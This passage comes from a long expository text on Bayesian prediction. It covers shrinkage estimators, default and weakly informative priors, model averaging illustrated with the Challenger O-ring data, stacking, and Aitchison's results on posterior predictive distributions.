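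With ten means and v = 1, the total squared error of least squares is 10 on average. For the James–Stein estimator, the average is 2 if all the true means are zero and 6.2 if their squares add up to 10. It rises toward 10 as the true means move farther from zero, but always stays below 10.

Many people find the result hard to believe because the ten quantities need not be related. But the guarantee applies only to the total error. The estimate for a mean far from the others can be worse than least squares, just as it would be for a single mean beyond the break-even distance. Choosing a sensible centre still matters, because the gain is tiny when the true means are far from it.

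Bayesian priors can achieve the same dominance. George and colleagues describe Stein's example, a prior whose density is inversely proportional to the distance from the centre raised to the power p − 2, where p is the number of means. They also prove similar results for whole predictive distributions. Stein's prior does not integrate to one, but some priors that do can also achieve dominance when there are five or more means.

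When the unknowns are related, a hierarchical prior takes the same idea further. It treats the individual means as draws from a group distribution with centre m and variance t², which have their own priors. The posterior then estimates both m and t², and each individual estimate shrinks towards the group's centre, more strongly when the members differ little. The volunteers in the parabola experiment could learn their two groups of curves in a similar way.

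Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht (2024), in *HBMIRT*, measured the benefit on simulated exams with 25 right-or-wrong questions. Each question has a slope, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The true slopes averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated slopes over 100 simulated data sets for each number of exam-takers. The fixed priors are all centred on 1.

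| Method | 50 people | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.05 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Fixed prior, standard deviation 10 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Fixed prior, standard deviation 2 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Hierarchical prior learned from the 25 questions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fixed prior matching the truth, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

A few extreme estimates inflate the maximum-likelihood figure for 50 people. With 100 people, the hierarchical prior has about half the error of maximum likelihood, while both wide priors do worse than using no prior.

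Answering "1" for every question is a useful benchmark, with an error of 0.20, the spread of the true slopes. With 100 people, the hierarchical prior only matches this error, so nearly all of its advantage comes from placing the slopes close to a common value. Its estimates capture little of how individual questions differ, because the simple formula for B puts a weight of 0.78 on the group mean when the maximum-likelihood variance is about 0.14 and the true variance is 0.04. In the simulations with the matching prior, the estimates moved 73 per cent of the way to that mean. With the learned prior, the estimate for a question whose slope is 0.2 above the average is about 0.13 too low.

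### Default priors in small samples

Bayesian software needs a prior for every unknown and usually supplies one if the user does not. Psychologists have studied the effects of these default priors in structural equation models, which are regressions among quantities, such as ability or distress, that have to be inferred from several measurements. Mplus, a popular commercial program for these models, by default gives each regression coefficient a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 100,000 and each separate variance a flat prior.

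The first of these looks alarming, but on its own it does little. With t² at ten billion, B is practically zero and the estimate is the least-squares one. The flat prior on a variance is more troublesome. Take n Gaussian readings with a known mean, and let S be the sum of their squared deviations. The posterior for the variance is

p(σ² | D) ∝ (σ²)^(−n/2) exp(−S/2σ²)

and its mean is S/(n − 4), whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate is S/n. With 104 readings the posterior mean is 4 per cent higher. With eight it is twice as high, and with four it is infinite. Van Erp and colleagues point out that at least three readings are needed for this posterior to exist at all.

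The same choice affects the parabola. Averaging over an unknown σ with a prior flat in log σ, a standard way to represent ignorance about the noise, gave a likelihood proportional to S(w)⁻² and a 72 per cent chance that the curve opens upwards. With a prior flat in σ², which is also standard, the likelihood is proportional to S(w)⁻¹ and the chance is 61 per cent.

Van de Schoot, Broere and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation*, tested the Mplus defaults on a realistic problem. They had data on 78 burn survivors, 15 of whom had needed mechanical ventilation, and wanted to know whether ventilation changed the course of post-traumatic stress symptoms over a year. They fitted a seven-parameter model to these data, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several small sample sizes. The table shows the results for data sets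 of eight patients. In its last column, an inverse-gamma prior that integrates to one replaces the flat prior on the variances.

| | Maximum likelihood | Mplus default priors | Proper prior on the variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the three variances | −9 to −23% | +55 to +84% | −10 to 0% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for the group difference | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| Data sets with a significant group difference | 28% | 5% | 17% |
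| Mean squared error of the slope variance | 9,770 | 72,300 | 12,070 |

Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value. The estimated difference between ventilated and other patients was almost the same under all three methods, with a bias below 2 per cent and nearly equal squared errors. The default priors, however, inflated the variances, which made the intervals so wide that a real difference went undetected in 95 per cent of the data sets. The defaults would have been harmless for a single best estimate of the difference, but they overstated the uncertainty, and measuring uncertainty is the main thing a full posterior is supposed to add.

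The proper prior corrected the bias and the coverage, but maximum likelihood still had the smallest squared error for all three variances. Whether that prior is an improvement therefore depends on whether bias and coverage matter more than squared error. The comparison also somewhat favors the prior, because van de Schoot and colleagues tried four priors on the variances and kept the one that came closest to the known answers.

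Other models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*, Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020) reviewed many simulation studies and concluded that very wide default priors can cause severe bias in small samples, often worse than the bias from methods without a prior. They found that only adding prior information reduced the bias, and they recommend against using Bayesian estimation naively with small samples.

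Smid and Winter's (2020) tutorial, *Dangers of the Defaults*, illustrates this warning with a model that follows people over four occasions and uses each person's starting level and rate of change to predict a later outcome. The model has 13 unknown parameters, and the tutorial uses sample sizes of 26, 52 and 325. With 26 people and Mplus's default priors, the posterior for the effect of the rate of change was visibly wider than the likelihood. Its standard deviation was about 95, far beyond any plausible value for the effect. There were still signs of a problem with 52 people. Yet the posterior for the average starting level showed no sign of a problem even with 26, so checking only one parameter can miss it.

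Informative priors gave much steadier results in this example, but Smid and Winter centred them on the true values used in the simulation. Van de Schoot and colleagues did the same when they showed that a narrower prior on the group difference made that difference easier to detect. Both demonstrations correspond to d = 0 in the break-even formula. This is the most favourable case, and a researcher with real data cannot ensure it.

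Methods without a prior can also fail. Van Erp and colleagues fitted a well-known model of industrialization and democracy to 35 countries by maximum likelihood and got a negative estimate for a variance, which cannot be negative. A prior that allows only positive variances rules this out.

### The objection that a prior is an opinion

Two people who analyse the same few readings with different priors can reach opposite conclusions, and the readings may be too weak to show who is right. Critics of Bayesian methods see this as a reason to keep priors out of science, and the burn study shows that the worry is justified. In the full sample of 78, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the group difference was 10.0 with a standard error of 4.1. With a prior centred on −10 and a variance of 1, the shrinkage formula gives about −9, so the analyst would report a clear effect in the opposite direction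 to the data.

Van de Schoot and colleagues found this through a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under a range of priors and reporting how the answer changed. They moved the prior's centre from 5 down to −10 and varied its width. With a prior variance of 1,000, the centre made no difference. With the centre at zero, the effect remained significant for variances of 20 or more and disappeared for variances of 10 or less. Readers can then judge whether a prior narrow enough to overturn the conclusion is believable. Van de Schoot and colleagues also urge researchers who find that a prior conflicts with the data to discuss the conflict openly rather than change the prior.

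Their final analysis used a prior centred on zero and gave a difference of 7.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 14.5. They state the prior variance as 20, but the shrinkage formula gives a difference of about 5.3 for that value. A variance of 50, which they mention when justifying their choice, gives about 7.4 and also fits the interval. The slip is probably harmless, but readers can catch it only because the prior was published. Papers often omit this information. Van Erp and colleagues cite a survey of 167 applied papers in psychology, of which 31 per cent had no discussion of their priors and another 24 per cent had too little detail to reconstruct them.

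A prior can also be tested before any data arrive. In prior predictive simulation, researchers draw parameter values from the prior, generate imaginary data from each, and check whether such data could occur. This requires knowledge of the measurements, which people often have even when they know nothing about the parameters. Smid and Winter give the example of a mathematics test scored from 0 to 100. Under the default prior in Mplus, the average score has a 50 per cent chance of being negative and only about a 0.04 per cent chance of lying between 0 and 100. For a questionnaire scored from 0 to 20, they suggest a prior with mean 10 and variance 15, which leaves about a 1 per cent chance of an average outside the scale. Someone who knows the questionnaire can choose this prior without a theory of the outcome.

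Priors of this kind are called weakly informative. They deliberately include less than the analyst knows, but enough to keep the estimates within reasonable bounds, so people with different opinions can often accept the same prior. Lüdtke and colleagues found that weakly informative priors on bounded quantities such as correlations stabilized the estimates in small samples, even when the priors were somewhat off-centre. But how weak a prior is depends on the problem. In the simulated exams, a seemingly modest standard deviation of 2 for the slopes was ten times their true spread, and with 100 people this prior did worse than maximum likelihood.

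For the parabola, the bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1 is a reasonable weakly informative prior. It implies heights at x = 2 mostly between −8 and 8, whereas the Mplus default implies typical heights of several hundred thousand. With the invented readings and σ = 0.1, it gives a 95 per cent interval for the new reading of about −4.3 to 5.3, compared with −5.3 to 6.9 under a flat prior. The interval is a fifth narrower and still contains the true height of 4, but its centre remains near zero.

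## When more than one model fits the data

With few noisy readings, the shape of the curve is often as uncertain as its coefficients. A line, a parabola and a cubic may all pass close to the same points and then diverge outside them. Many analysts try several shapes, keep the one that looks best and then ignore their uncertainty about the choice. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) cites a simulation by Adams that shows how misleading this can be. Adams tried 114 ways of building a regression on data in which the outcome was unrelated to the predictors. The p-value, which measures how surprising a fit would be if there were no real relation, should average 0.5 on such data, but it averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that used a standard automatic method to select predictors.

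The Bayesian alternative treats the choice of model as one more unknown and gives every candidate a probability.

### The marginal likelihood

For a model M, Bayes' theorem gives

p(M | D) ∝ p(D | M) p(M)

where p(M) is the model's prior probability. The other factor is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that the model's prior allows:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) π(w | M) dw

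Least squares compares models at their best-fitting parameter values, so a more flexible version of a model can never fit worse than the original. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, which also take into account the parameter values that fit badly.

With one Gaussian unknown, the integral has an exact answer. Let v be the variance of the least-squares estimate ŵ, and let the prior have centre m and variance t². Then

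p(D | M) = (best-fit likelihood) × √(v/(v + t²)) × exp(−(ŵ − m)²/2(v + t²))

The square root is roughly the fraction of the prior's range that the data leave open, so it penalizes a model that allowed a huge range of values beforehand. The exponential penalizes a model whose prior was in the wrong place.

Suppose the four dots gave ŵ = 1 at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.03. One model puts w within about 0.1 of +1, and a vaguer one puts it within about 10 of zero. Both allow w = 1, so their best fits are equally good. But the square-root factor is 0.92 for the specific model and 0.023 for the vague one, so the data favour the specific model by a factor of about 39. If ŵ had been 5, the data would have overwhelmingly favoured the vague model. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes only flexibility that isn't needed to explain the data.

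For a model with k parameters and a large number n of observations, Draper gives the approximation

log p(D | M) ≈ log(best-fit likelihood) − (k/2) log n + (k/2) log 2π

Each additional parameter has to multiply the best-fit likelihood by √(n/2π) just to break even.

Nobody has to choose a winner. Bayesian model averaging predicts with all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

p(y | D) = Σ p(y | D, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | D)

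### Upward or downward

The two halves of the experimenters' recipe for the parabola can be treated as an upward and a downward model, each with prior probability one half. Under the upward model, the spread of w around +1 adds to the error in the least-squares estimate, so ŵ is Gaussian around +1 with variance

V = σ²/0.0164 + 0.01

and under the downward model it is Gaussian around −1 with the same variance. Dividing one bell curve by the other leaves

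odds of upward to downward = exp(2ŵ/V)

For the invented readings, ŵ is 0.20 and V is 0.62, so the odds are 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66 per cent. This matches the earlier result with a two-humped prior because averaging two models is the same calculation as using one model with both humps in its prior.

The same formula gives the earlier probabilities for ŵ = 1. The table lists them beside the results of a solver who always keeps only the more probable direction. The last two columns are averages over many repetitions of the task.

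| Noise σ | Probability of upward if ŵ = 1 | Chosen direction is right | Coverage of the chosen model's 95% interval for a new reading at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 63% | 59% |

At the lowest noise level, discarding the less probable model costs nothing. At the highest, with ŵ = 1, the upward model on its own predicts a reading of 4 give or take 0.57, while the solver's own calculation leaves a 45 per cent chance of a reading near −4. A useful way to see the omission is to split the variance of the averaged forecast:

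total variance = Σ πₖ sₖ² + Σ πₖ (μₖ − μ)²

Here πₖ is the probability of model k, μₖ and sₖ² are the mean and variance of its forecast, and μ is the overall mean. In this case the variance within the models is 0.32 and the variance between them is 15.8, which drops to zero if we choose one model.

In an experiment by Jegminat and colleagues, volunteers behaved as though they kept both possibilities open. As the noise rose, their answers to the same four dots split into an upper and a lower cluster. Neither least squares nor the single most probable w can reproduce this pattern, because each gives a forecast with only one peak.

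### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off because a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the night before, engineers had worried that the rings would seal poorly in the cold. The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F.

Each flight had six such joints, giving 138 observations of whether the main ring had eroded. In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, to these data. Extrapolating the curve to 31°F gave a mean erosion probability of 0.88, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper calculated that this prediction carries as much information as testing about three joints at 31°F would, which seems a lot for a temperature 22 degrees colder than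 any in the data.

Draper reanalysed the data with six models, giving each the same prior probability. Three used temperature alone, with slightly different S-shaped curves. One added leak-test pressure, one added the square of temperature, and one assumed temperature had no effect.

| Model | Mean erosion probability at 31°F | Variance | Posterior probability of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.009 | 28% |
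| Logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.023 | 29% |
| Probit curve | 0.85 | 0.033 | 30% |
| Logistic, with pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 6% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared | 0.54 | 0.204 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.5% |

All the models except the last are almost indistinguishable over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown. The two with an extra term have lower probabilities mainly because, with 138 observations, the approximation above divides a model's probability by 4.7 for each additional parameter.

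Averaging over all six models leaves the mean at 0.88 but raises the variance to 0.047, about twice that of the logistic curve alone. The 90 per cent interval widens to between 0.33 and 1, and the information shrinks to the equivalent of about one tested joint. The model with temperature squared has a probability of only 6 per cent but contributes over 40 per cent of the variance, so dropping improbable models would remove the largest source of uncertainty.

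Averaging would not have changed the decision, since a launch at 31°F looks unacceptably dangerous in both analyses. We also can't tell from one flight which interval was better calibrated. But as this case shows, a model can fit the data well and still be unreliable far outside them. The widening also has a limit. Draper mentions an analysis in which Lavine assumed only that joints fail independently and that the risk does not decrease as the temperature drops, and still placed the best estimate between 0.33 and 1.

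Model averaging accounts only for the possibilities included in the average. Draper's other example is a set of forecasts of the 1986 oil price, made in 1980 with ten economic models under twelve scenarios. The main scenario implied a range of about $27 to $51 a barrel. Averaging over all the scenarios and adding forecast error widened this to about $20 to $92, with a 1 per cent chance of a price below $14. The wider range was a clear improvement, but the actual price, about $13, still fell outside it.

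### Why prefer the simpler curve?

Philosophers have long asked what justifies choosing a simple curve over a complicated one that fits better. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave an influential answer in 1994, based on work by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. They argued that simplicity matters because it helps prediction, and that this justification doesn't assume the world is simple.

In the parabola example, the true curve misses the four dots by a total squared error of 4σ² on average. Fitting w lowers this to 3σ². For four new readings at the same positions, the fitted curve's total squared error would average 5σ². The error on the original dots therefore understates the error on new readings by 2σ² on average, which overstates the log-likelihood by one unit. Akaike showed that, in large samples, this overstatement is about one unit for each fitted parameter. His criterion subtracts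 it, and the curve with the highest corrected score should predict best.

Bandyopadhayay, Boik and Basu (1996), in *The Curve Fitting Problem*, use Bayes' theorem to choose between models. They use the prior probability to represent simplicity and the likelihood to represent goodness of fit. A line gets a prior of 1/2, a parabola 1/4 and a cubic 1/8, and the remaining 1/8 goes to everything else. They require the highest coefficient in each family to differ from zero. Otherwise a line would also count as a parabola with zero bend, which would seem to make it the less probable of the two.

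Their example has nine monthly readings of a household's gas consumption against the coldness of the weather. The best-fit likelihoods are 0.0173 for the line, 0.0199 for the parabola and 0.0310 for the cubic. Multiplying by the priors, which halve with each extra parameter, gives 0.0087, 0.0050 and 0.0039, so the line scores highest, as it does under Akaike's criterion. Halving the prior is equivalent to subtracting 0.69 from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter, whereas Akaike's criterion subtracts 1. The two sides therefore choose the same curve here, but for different reasons.

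The Bayesian reason is the weaker one in this version. Bandyopadhayay and colleagues use the best-fit likelihood instead of averaging the likelihood over the prior. They justify this with very wide priors whose widths they tie together so that the built-in penalty for flexibility is the same for every model and cancels. The preference for the line then comes entirely from the models' prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They defend these numbers by arguing that simple hypotheses are easier to work with, and that a practical reason can also be a reason for belief. Someone who doubts the second claim has no reason to accept these prior probabilities.

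Their criticism of Forster and Sober is better. They argue that whether the simpler curve predicts better depends on the future data. They imagine a February in which the house burns 870 cubic feet of gas a day. The line predicts 934 and the parabola 924, so the more complicated curve is closer. The example is unconvincing because the owner had insulated the attic in the meantime, and they grant Forster and Sober's likely reply that no curve could have anticipated the insulation. One month also can't show how a rule performs on average.

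But the general point holds for extrapolation. Akaike's correction, as derived above, applies to new readings at positions like the old ones. For a single reading at x = 2, the expected squared gap from the fitted parabola is about 977σ², and the correction of 2σ² for the four dots doesn't estimate that error. Knowing that w is near +1 or −1 does help at x = 2, and a prior can include that information, which a parameter count can't.

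Forster and Sober themselves raised another difficulty, the sub-family problem. After seeing the dots, someone could propose the "model" that w is exactly 0.20. It has no adjustable parameters and fits as well as any parabola of the form y = wx² can, so it scores better on Akaike's criterion than the family it came from. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* proposes comparing only models that we have reason to consider independently of the current data. Bayesian calculations need a similar restriction, because a prior drawn tightly around the estimate after the fact would give a very high marginal likelihood. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes Not Bust*, also defend a Bayesian answer to Forster and Sober, using a different formal measure of simplicity.

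### The width of the prior

The penalty for flexibility depends on how wide the prior is, even when the width barely affects the forecast. Suppose the upward model and a vague model centred on zero have equal prior probability before the invented readings at σ = 0.1 are taken into account. The vague model's posterior probability is then 12 per cent if its prior has a standard deviation of 10, and 1.3 per cent if the standard deviation is 100. Its forecast for x = 2 is practically the same in both cases, and almost identical to the flat-prior forecast.

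*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Priors with scales of 10, 100 and 1,000 are all essentially flat over that range, but increasing the scale from 10 to 100 divides the model's probability by about 10, and increasing it to 1,000 divides it by about 100. Few analysts could justify choosing 10 over 100. A completely flat prior over an infinite range is worse, because its marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary constant.

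One response is to avoid comparing models. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend fitting the largest sensible model with a prior that keeps its predictions reasonable. Independent priors on the coefficients do not achieve this because, with standardized predictors, each added predictor increases the variance of the predictions by the same amount. A model with 100 predictors therefore allows outcomes ten times as spread out as a model with one. Holding the total variance fixed as predictors are added removes the problem.

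Riha and colleagues tested the advice by simulation, first on a regression with a single predictor. With 100 observations and a very small true slope, leaving the predictor out gave slightly better forecasts, even though the smaller model was false. Averaging the two models sometimes predicted slightly better than either. Over the whole range of slopes, however, the model with the predictor was the most reliable choice. Requiring a Bayes factor above six before including the predictor did worst at moderate slopes, because this rule is equivalent to a prior probability of about 86 per cent that the slope is exactly zero. In their harder examples too, a simpler model rarely predicted much better than a large one with a well-chosen prior, and when it did, the large model's prior was often the problem.

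### Stacking, for when every model is wrong

Model averaging assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, the weights still move towards a single model as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the readings come from a Gaussian with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, while the eight candidates have means 1, 2, ..., 8. If n readings average 3.4, the odds favouring the nearest candidate, with mean 3, over the one with mean 4 are exp(0.1n) to 1. These odds are 2.7 to 1 after ten readings and about 22,000 to 1 after a hundred, so the analyst becomes practically certain of a false model.

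A blend of the candidates would predict better than any one of them. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the density it gave to what happened. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average loss in log score from using one distribution when another is true, measured in nats. Model averaging converges on the candidate with the smallest divergence, which here is 0.08 nats. Mixing 60 per cent of the candidate with mean 3 and 40 per cent of the one with mean 4 reduces the loss to about 0.01 nats.

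Stacking looks for such blends directly. It leaves out each reading in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the density that each model gives to the missing reading. It then chooses the weights that maximize

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the readings except the i-th, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The weights are not probabilities that the models are true. They describe the mixture that would have predicted the left-out readings best. Because each model has already learned from the other readings, the width of its prior matters much less. Duplicates do no harm either. With 15 readings, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. The copies drew model averaging towards that candidate and made its forecasts worse, whereas stacking hardly changed.

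In a harder test, the outcome depended on 15 predictors and each candidate model contained only one of them. Stacking gave the best forecasts at nearly every sample size from 5 to 200, but it still could not recover the true process. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats Yao and colleagues' concession that a weighted mixture of forecasts cannot reproduce a process that combines its components in another way, such as by adding their effects. Yao and colleagues would prefer one larger model containing all the candidates when building one is feasible.

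Sparse data are a more serious problem, because stacking has to estimate its weights from the same readings. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their fast approximation to leaving readings out was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) reports disappointing results for stacking in a study of extreme events, although none of the candidate models was true. It suggests that the sample may have been too small for stacking's large-sample advantage to appear, and points to a later version, hierarchical stacking, whose weights vary with the circumstances of each prediction. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, scores the blend on all the data and penalizes models that fit much better than they predict.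 In Vassend's tests this matched or beat stacking, especially when the sample was small.

Stacking can perform poorly on a small problem when the true model is on the list, as the four dots show. With the invented readings and σ = 0.1, the upward model predicts three of the four left-out dots slightly better than the downward model does. Stacking then gives the upward model a weight of 100 per cent, while model averaging gives it 66 per cent. Stacking scores the blend one reading at a time, as if each dot could come from a different parabola, but all four dots and the new reading come from the same one. The parabola does open upwards in this case, but the stacked forecast allows no chance that it opens downwards.

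## Predicting by averaging over the posterior

An analyst who has chosen a noise model, a prior and one or more candidate curves can calculate the posterior predictive distribution. In the parabola example, this distribution had two advantages over a plug-in prediction from least squares. Its width reflected the uncertainty better, and its centre was informed by the prior. A third advantage appears when the predicted quantity is a non-linear function of the parameters, because averaging then moves the centre even under a flat prior. Only the gain from the prior needs outside knowledge, so it helps to measure the three gains separately.

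### Uncertainty about the curve adds to the noise

The variance of a new reading y is the posterior variance of the curve's height, f(x), plus the variance of the fresh measurement error:

var(y | D) = var(f(x) | D) + σ²

*Bayesian inference and prediction*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, derives the same sum for a curve with any number of unknown coefficients.

Under a flat prior, the variance of f(x) is a multiple of σ². The multiple is called the leverage, h:

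h = (variance of the fitted height at x) / σ²

The predictive variance is then σ²(1 + h). For the mean of n readings, h is 1/n. For the parabola, h is x⁴/0.0164, which is 0.006 at the inner dots, 0.49 at the outer dots, 61 at x = 1 and 976 at x = 2. These values depend only on the x-positions of the dots and of the prediction, so an experimenter can calculate them before taking any readings.

The leverages at the measured positions always add up to the number of fitted parameters, which is one for the parabola. Their average is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of readings, here a quarter. This ratio is a reasonable guide to the leverage of a new reading inside the range of the data, but not at x = 2, where the leverage is almost four thousand times that average.

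### What the extra width is worth

Under a flat prior, both predictions are Gaussians centred on the fitted height f̂. The plug-in prediction has variance σ², and the posterior prediction has variance σ²(1 + h). We can compare them by their average KL divergence from the true distribution of the new reading, a Gaussian centred on f with variance σ².

For a forecast centred on f̂ with variance cσ², the divergence is

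½ [log c + 1/c + (f̂ − f)²/cσ² − 1]

where log is the natural logarithm. The squared error (f̂ − f)² averages hσ² over many repetitions of the experiment, so the average divergence is

½ [log c + (1 + h)/c − 1]

The plug-in prediction has c = 1, which gives an average loss of h/2. The posterior prediction has c = 1 + h, so the last two terms cancel and the average loss is ½ log(1 + h). Since log(1 + h) is smaller than h for every positive h, the posterior prediction has the smaller average loss.

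| New reading to predict | Leverage h | Plug-in loss (nats) | Posterior loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantity, after 20 readings | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.0244 |
| Same quantity, after 5 readings | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| Same quantity, after 1 reading | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Parabola at x = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Parabola at x = 1 | 61 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Parabola at x = 2 | 976 | 488 | 3.4 |

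The gain is modest when estimating a mean, even with one reading. A difference of 0.15 nats means the posterior prediction typically gives the actual outcome a density about 17 per cent higher. With 20 readings, the difference is under a tenth of one per cent. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) shows that this pattern holds generally in large samples, where the two kinds of prediction have the same leading loss term and differ only in smaller ones.

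At x = 2, the plug-in loss is very large because it grows with the square of the error measured in units of σ. In the invented case, it is about 510 nats, compared with 3.5 for the posterior prediction. The average losses are the same at all three of the experimenters' noise levels because the leverage doesn't depend on σ.

The widening does not have to be exact. The formula with c has its minimum at c = 1 + h, but a somewhat wider forecast still beats the plug-in prediction. When a mean is estimated from one reading, the best variance is 2σ², and any variance between σ² and 4.9σ² beats the plug-in value of σ². *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) proves a general version of this result for any estimated centre and any number of dimensions, so it also applies to ridge regression.

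Whether widening the forecast helps depends on how we score it. Under squared error only the centre matters, so widening gains nothing. *On Predictive Density Estimation under α-divergence Loss* (2018) shows that widening helps under many other measures of the distance between two distributions. It does not help under the reverse KL divergence, which averages over outcomes drawn from the forecast instead of from the true distribution. The average loss is then ½(h + c − 1 − log c), which is smallest at c = 1, the plug-in prediction. The ordinary KL divergence is the more natural choice for forecasts that will be compared with real outcomes, because it measures the expected loss in log score.

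### When the noise level is also unknown

So far σ has been known. If the same few readings must also supply σ, the plug-in prediction has a second source of overconfidence. Take n Gaussian readings with mean ȳ, and let s² be the sum of their squared deviations from ȳ divided by n − 1. With a prior flat in the mean and in log σ, averaging over both unknowns gives

y = ȳ + s √(1 + 1/n) × t

where t follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root is the leverage correction again. The heavier tails of the t distribution allow for the possibility that the readings happened to lie close together and made the noise look smaller than it is.

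The usual plug-in interval is ȳ ± 1.96σ̂, where σ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides the sum of squares by n. A new reading falls inside it when

|t| < 1.96 √((n − 1)/(n + 1))

so we can calculate its true coverage exactly. The table compares this with the coverage when σ is known and only the mean is plugged in. The last column compares the widths of the posterior interval and the plug-in interval when σ is unknown.

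| Readings | Coverage of a "95%" plug-in interval, σ known | Coverage, σ estimated | Posterior width divided by plug-in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 70% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 93% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 94% | 92% | 1.1 |

With three readings, a nominal 95 per cent interval that treats the estimated mean and σ as exact misses almost a third of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from ignoring the uncertainty in σ, so correcting only for leverage, which accounts for uncertainty in the mean, removes the smaller part of it.

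The posterior interval has exactly 95 per cent coverage for every n. It is identical to the classical prediction interval, which comes from the sampling distribution of (y − ȳ)/s and uses no prior. A classical statistician would say that the method produces an interval containing the new reading in 95 per cent of repeated experiments, while a Bayesian would say that, given these particular readings, the new one has a 95 per cent chance of falling inside the interval.

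Tian and colleagues prove that the prior flat in log σ also gives prediction bounds with exact coverage for every location-scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only in position and width. Engineers use Weibull and lognormal distributions to predict failures, and the logarithms of lifetimes that follow these distributions belong to location-scale families.

The result depends on the prior. With a prior flat in σ² instead, the interval from five readings would be more than twice as wide and would contain the new reading 99.6 per cent of the time.

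When no exact formula is available, an analyst can still correct the width without a prior. Tian and colleagues describe one method, the calibration bootstrap. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and checks how often the plug-in bound covers a simulated new reading. If a nominal 95 per cent bound covers only 85 per cent of new readings, the analyst uses a higher nominal level. This reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n².

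A simpler bootstrap averages the plug-in forecasts from all the refitted models, much as a posterior prediction averages over parameter values. For many standard distributions, this gives a lower average KL divergence than the plug-in prediction in large samples, but its coverage error is still of order 1/n. Averaging over parameter values therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage, because their spread also has to be right.

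For the parabola with unknown σ, the posterior prediction at x = 2 has three degrees of freedom, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −5.5 to 7.1. With σ known to be 0.1, the interval was −5.3 to 6.9. The intervals are similar because the heavier tails happen to compensate for an estimate of σ that is too small.

### Aitchison's theorems

In 1975 John Aitchison proved two results that explain why averaging does so well in these examples. One of them is very general. If the parameters come from the prior π, the model is correct, and we score forecasts by KL divergence, then no forecasting method has a smaller average loss than the posterior predictive distribution.

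The proof is short. For given data D, the expected loss of a forecast q(y), averaged over the posterior, is

constant − ∫ p(y | D) log q(y) dy

where the constant does not depend on q. If we replace q by the posterior predictive distribution p(y | D), the expected loss falls by the KL divergence between p(y | D) and q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So p(y | D) is the best forecast for every possible data set, and therefore also on average.

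The theorem doesn't require Gaussian errors, a large sample or a particular kind of model. But it averages over the forecaster's own prior, so it gives no guarantee if the parameters come from a different distribution.

Aitchison's other theorem is narrower but stronger. For Gaussian readings with known variance, the posterior prediction from a flat prior dominates the maximum-likelihood plug-in prediction, meaning that its expected loss is smaller whatever the true mean is. For one unknown, this follows from the formulas h/2 and ½ log(1 + h), because neither depends on the true mean. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) describes the extension to regression with known noise, where the flat-prior prediction dominates the least-squares plug-in. These results give a reason to prefer averaging in these cases even if one rejects every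 informative prior.

Outside the Gaussian case, Kuboki notes that a Bayesian forecast with a vague prior often has a smaller expected loss than a plug-in forecast whatever the true parameter is, though this is not guaranteed.

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about the truth at all. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so for any outcome y,

log ∫ p(y | w) p(w | D) dw ≥ ∫ log p(y | w) p(w | D) dw

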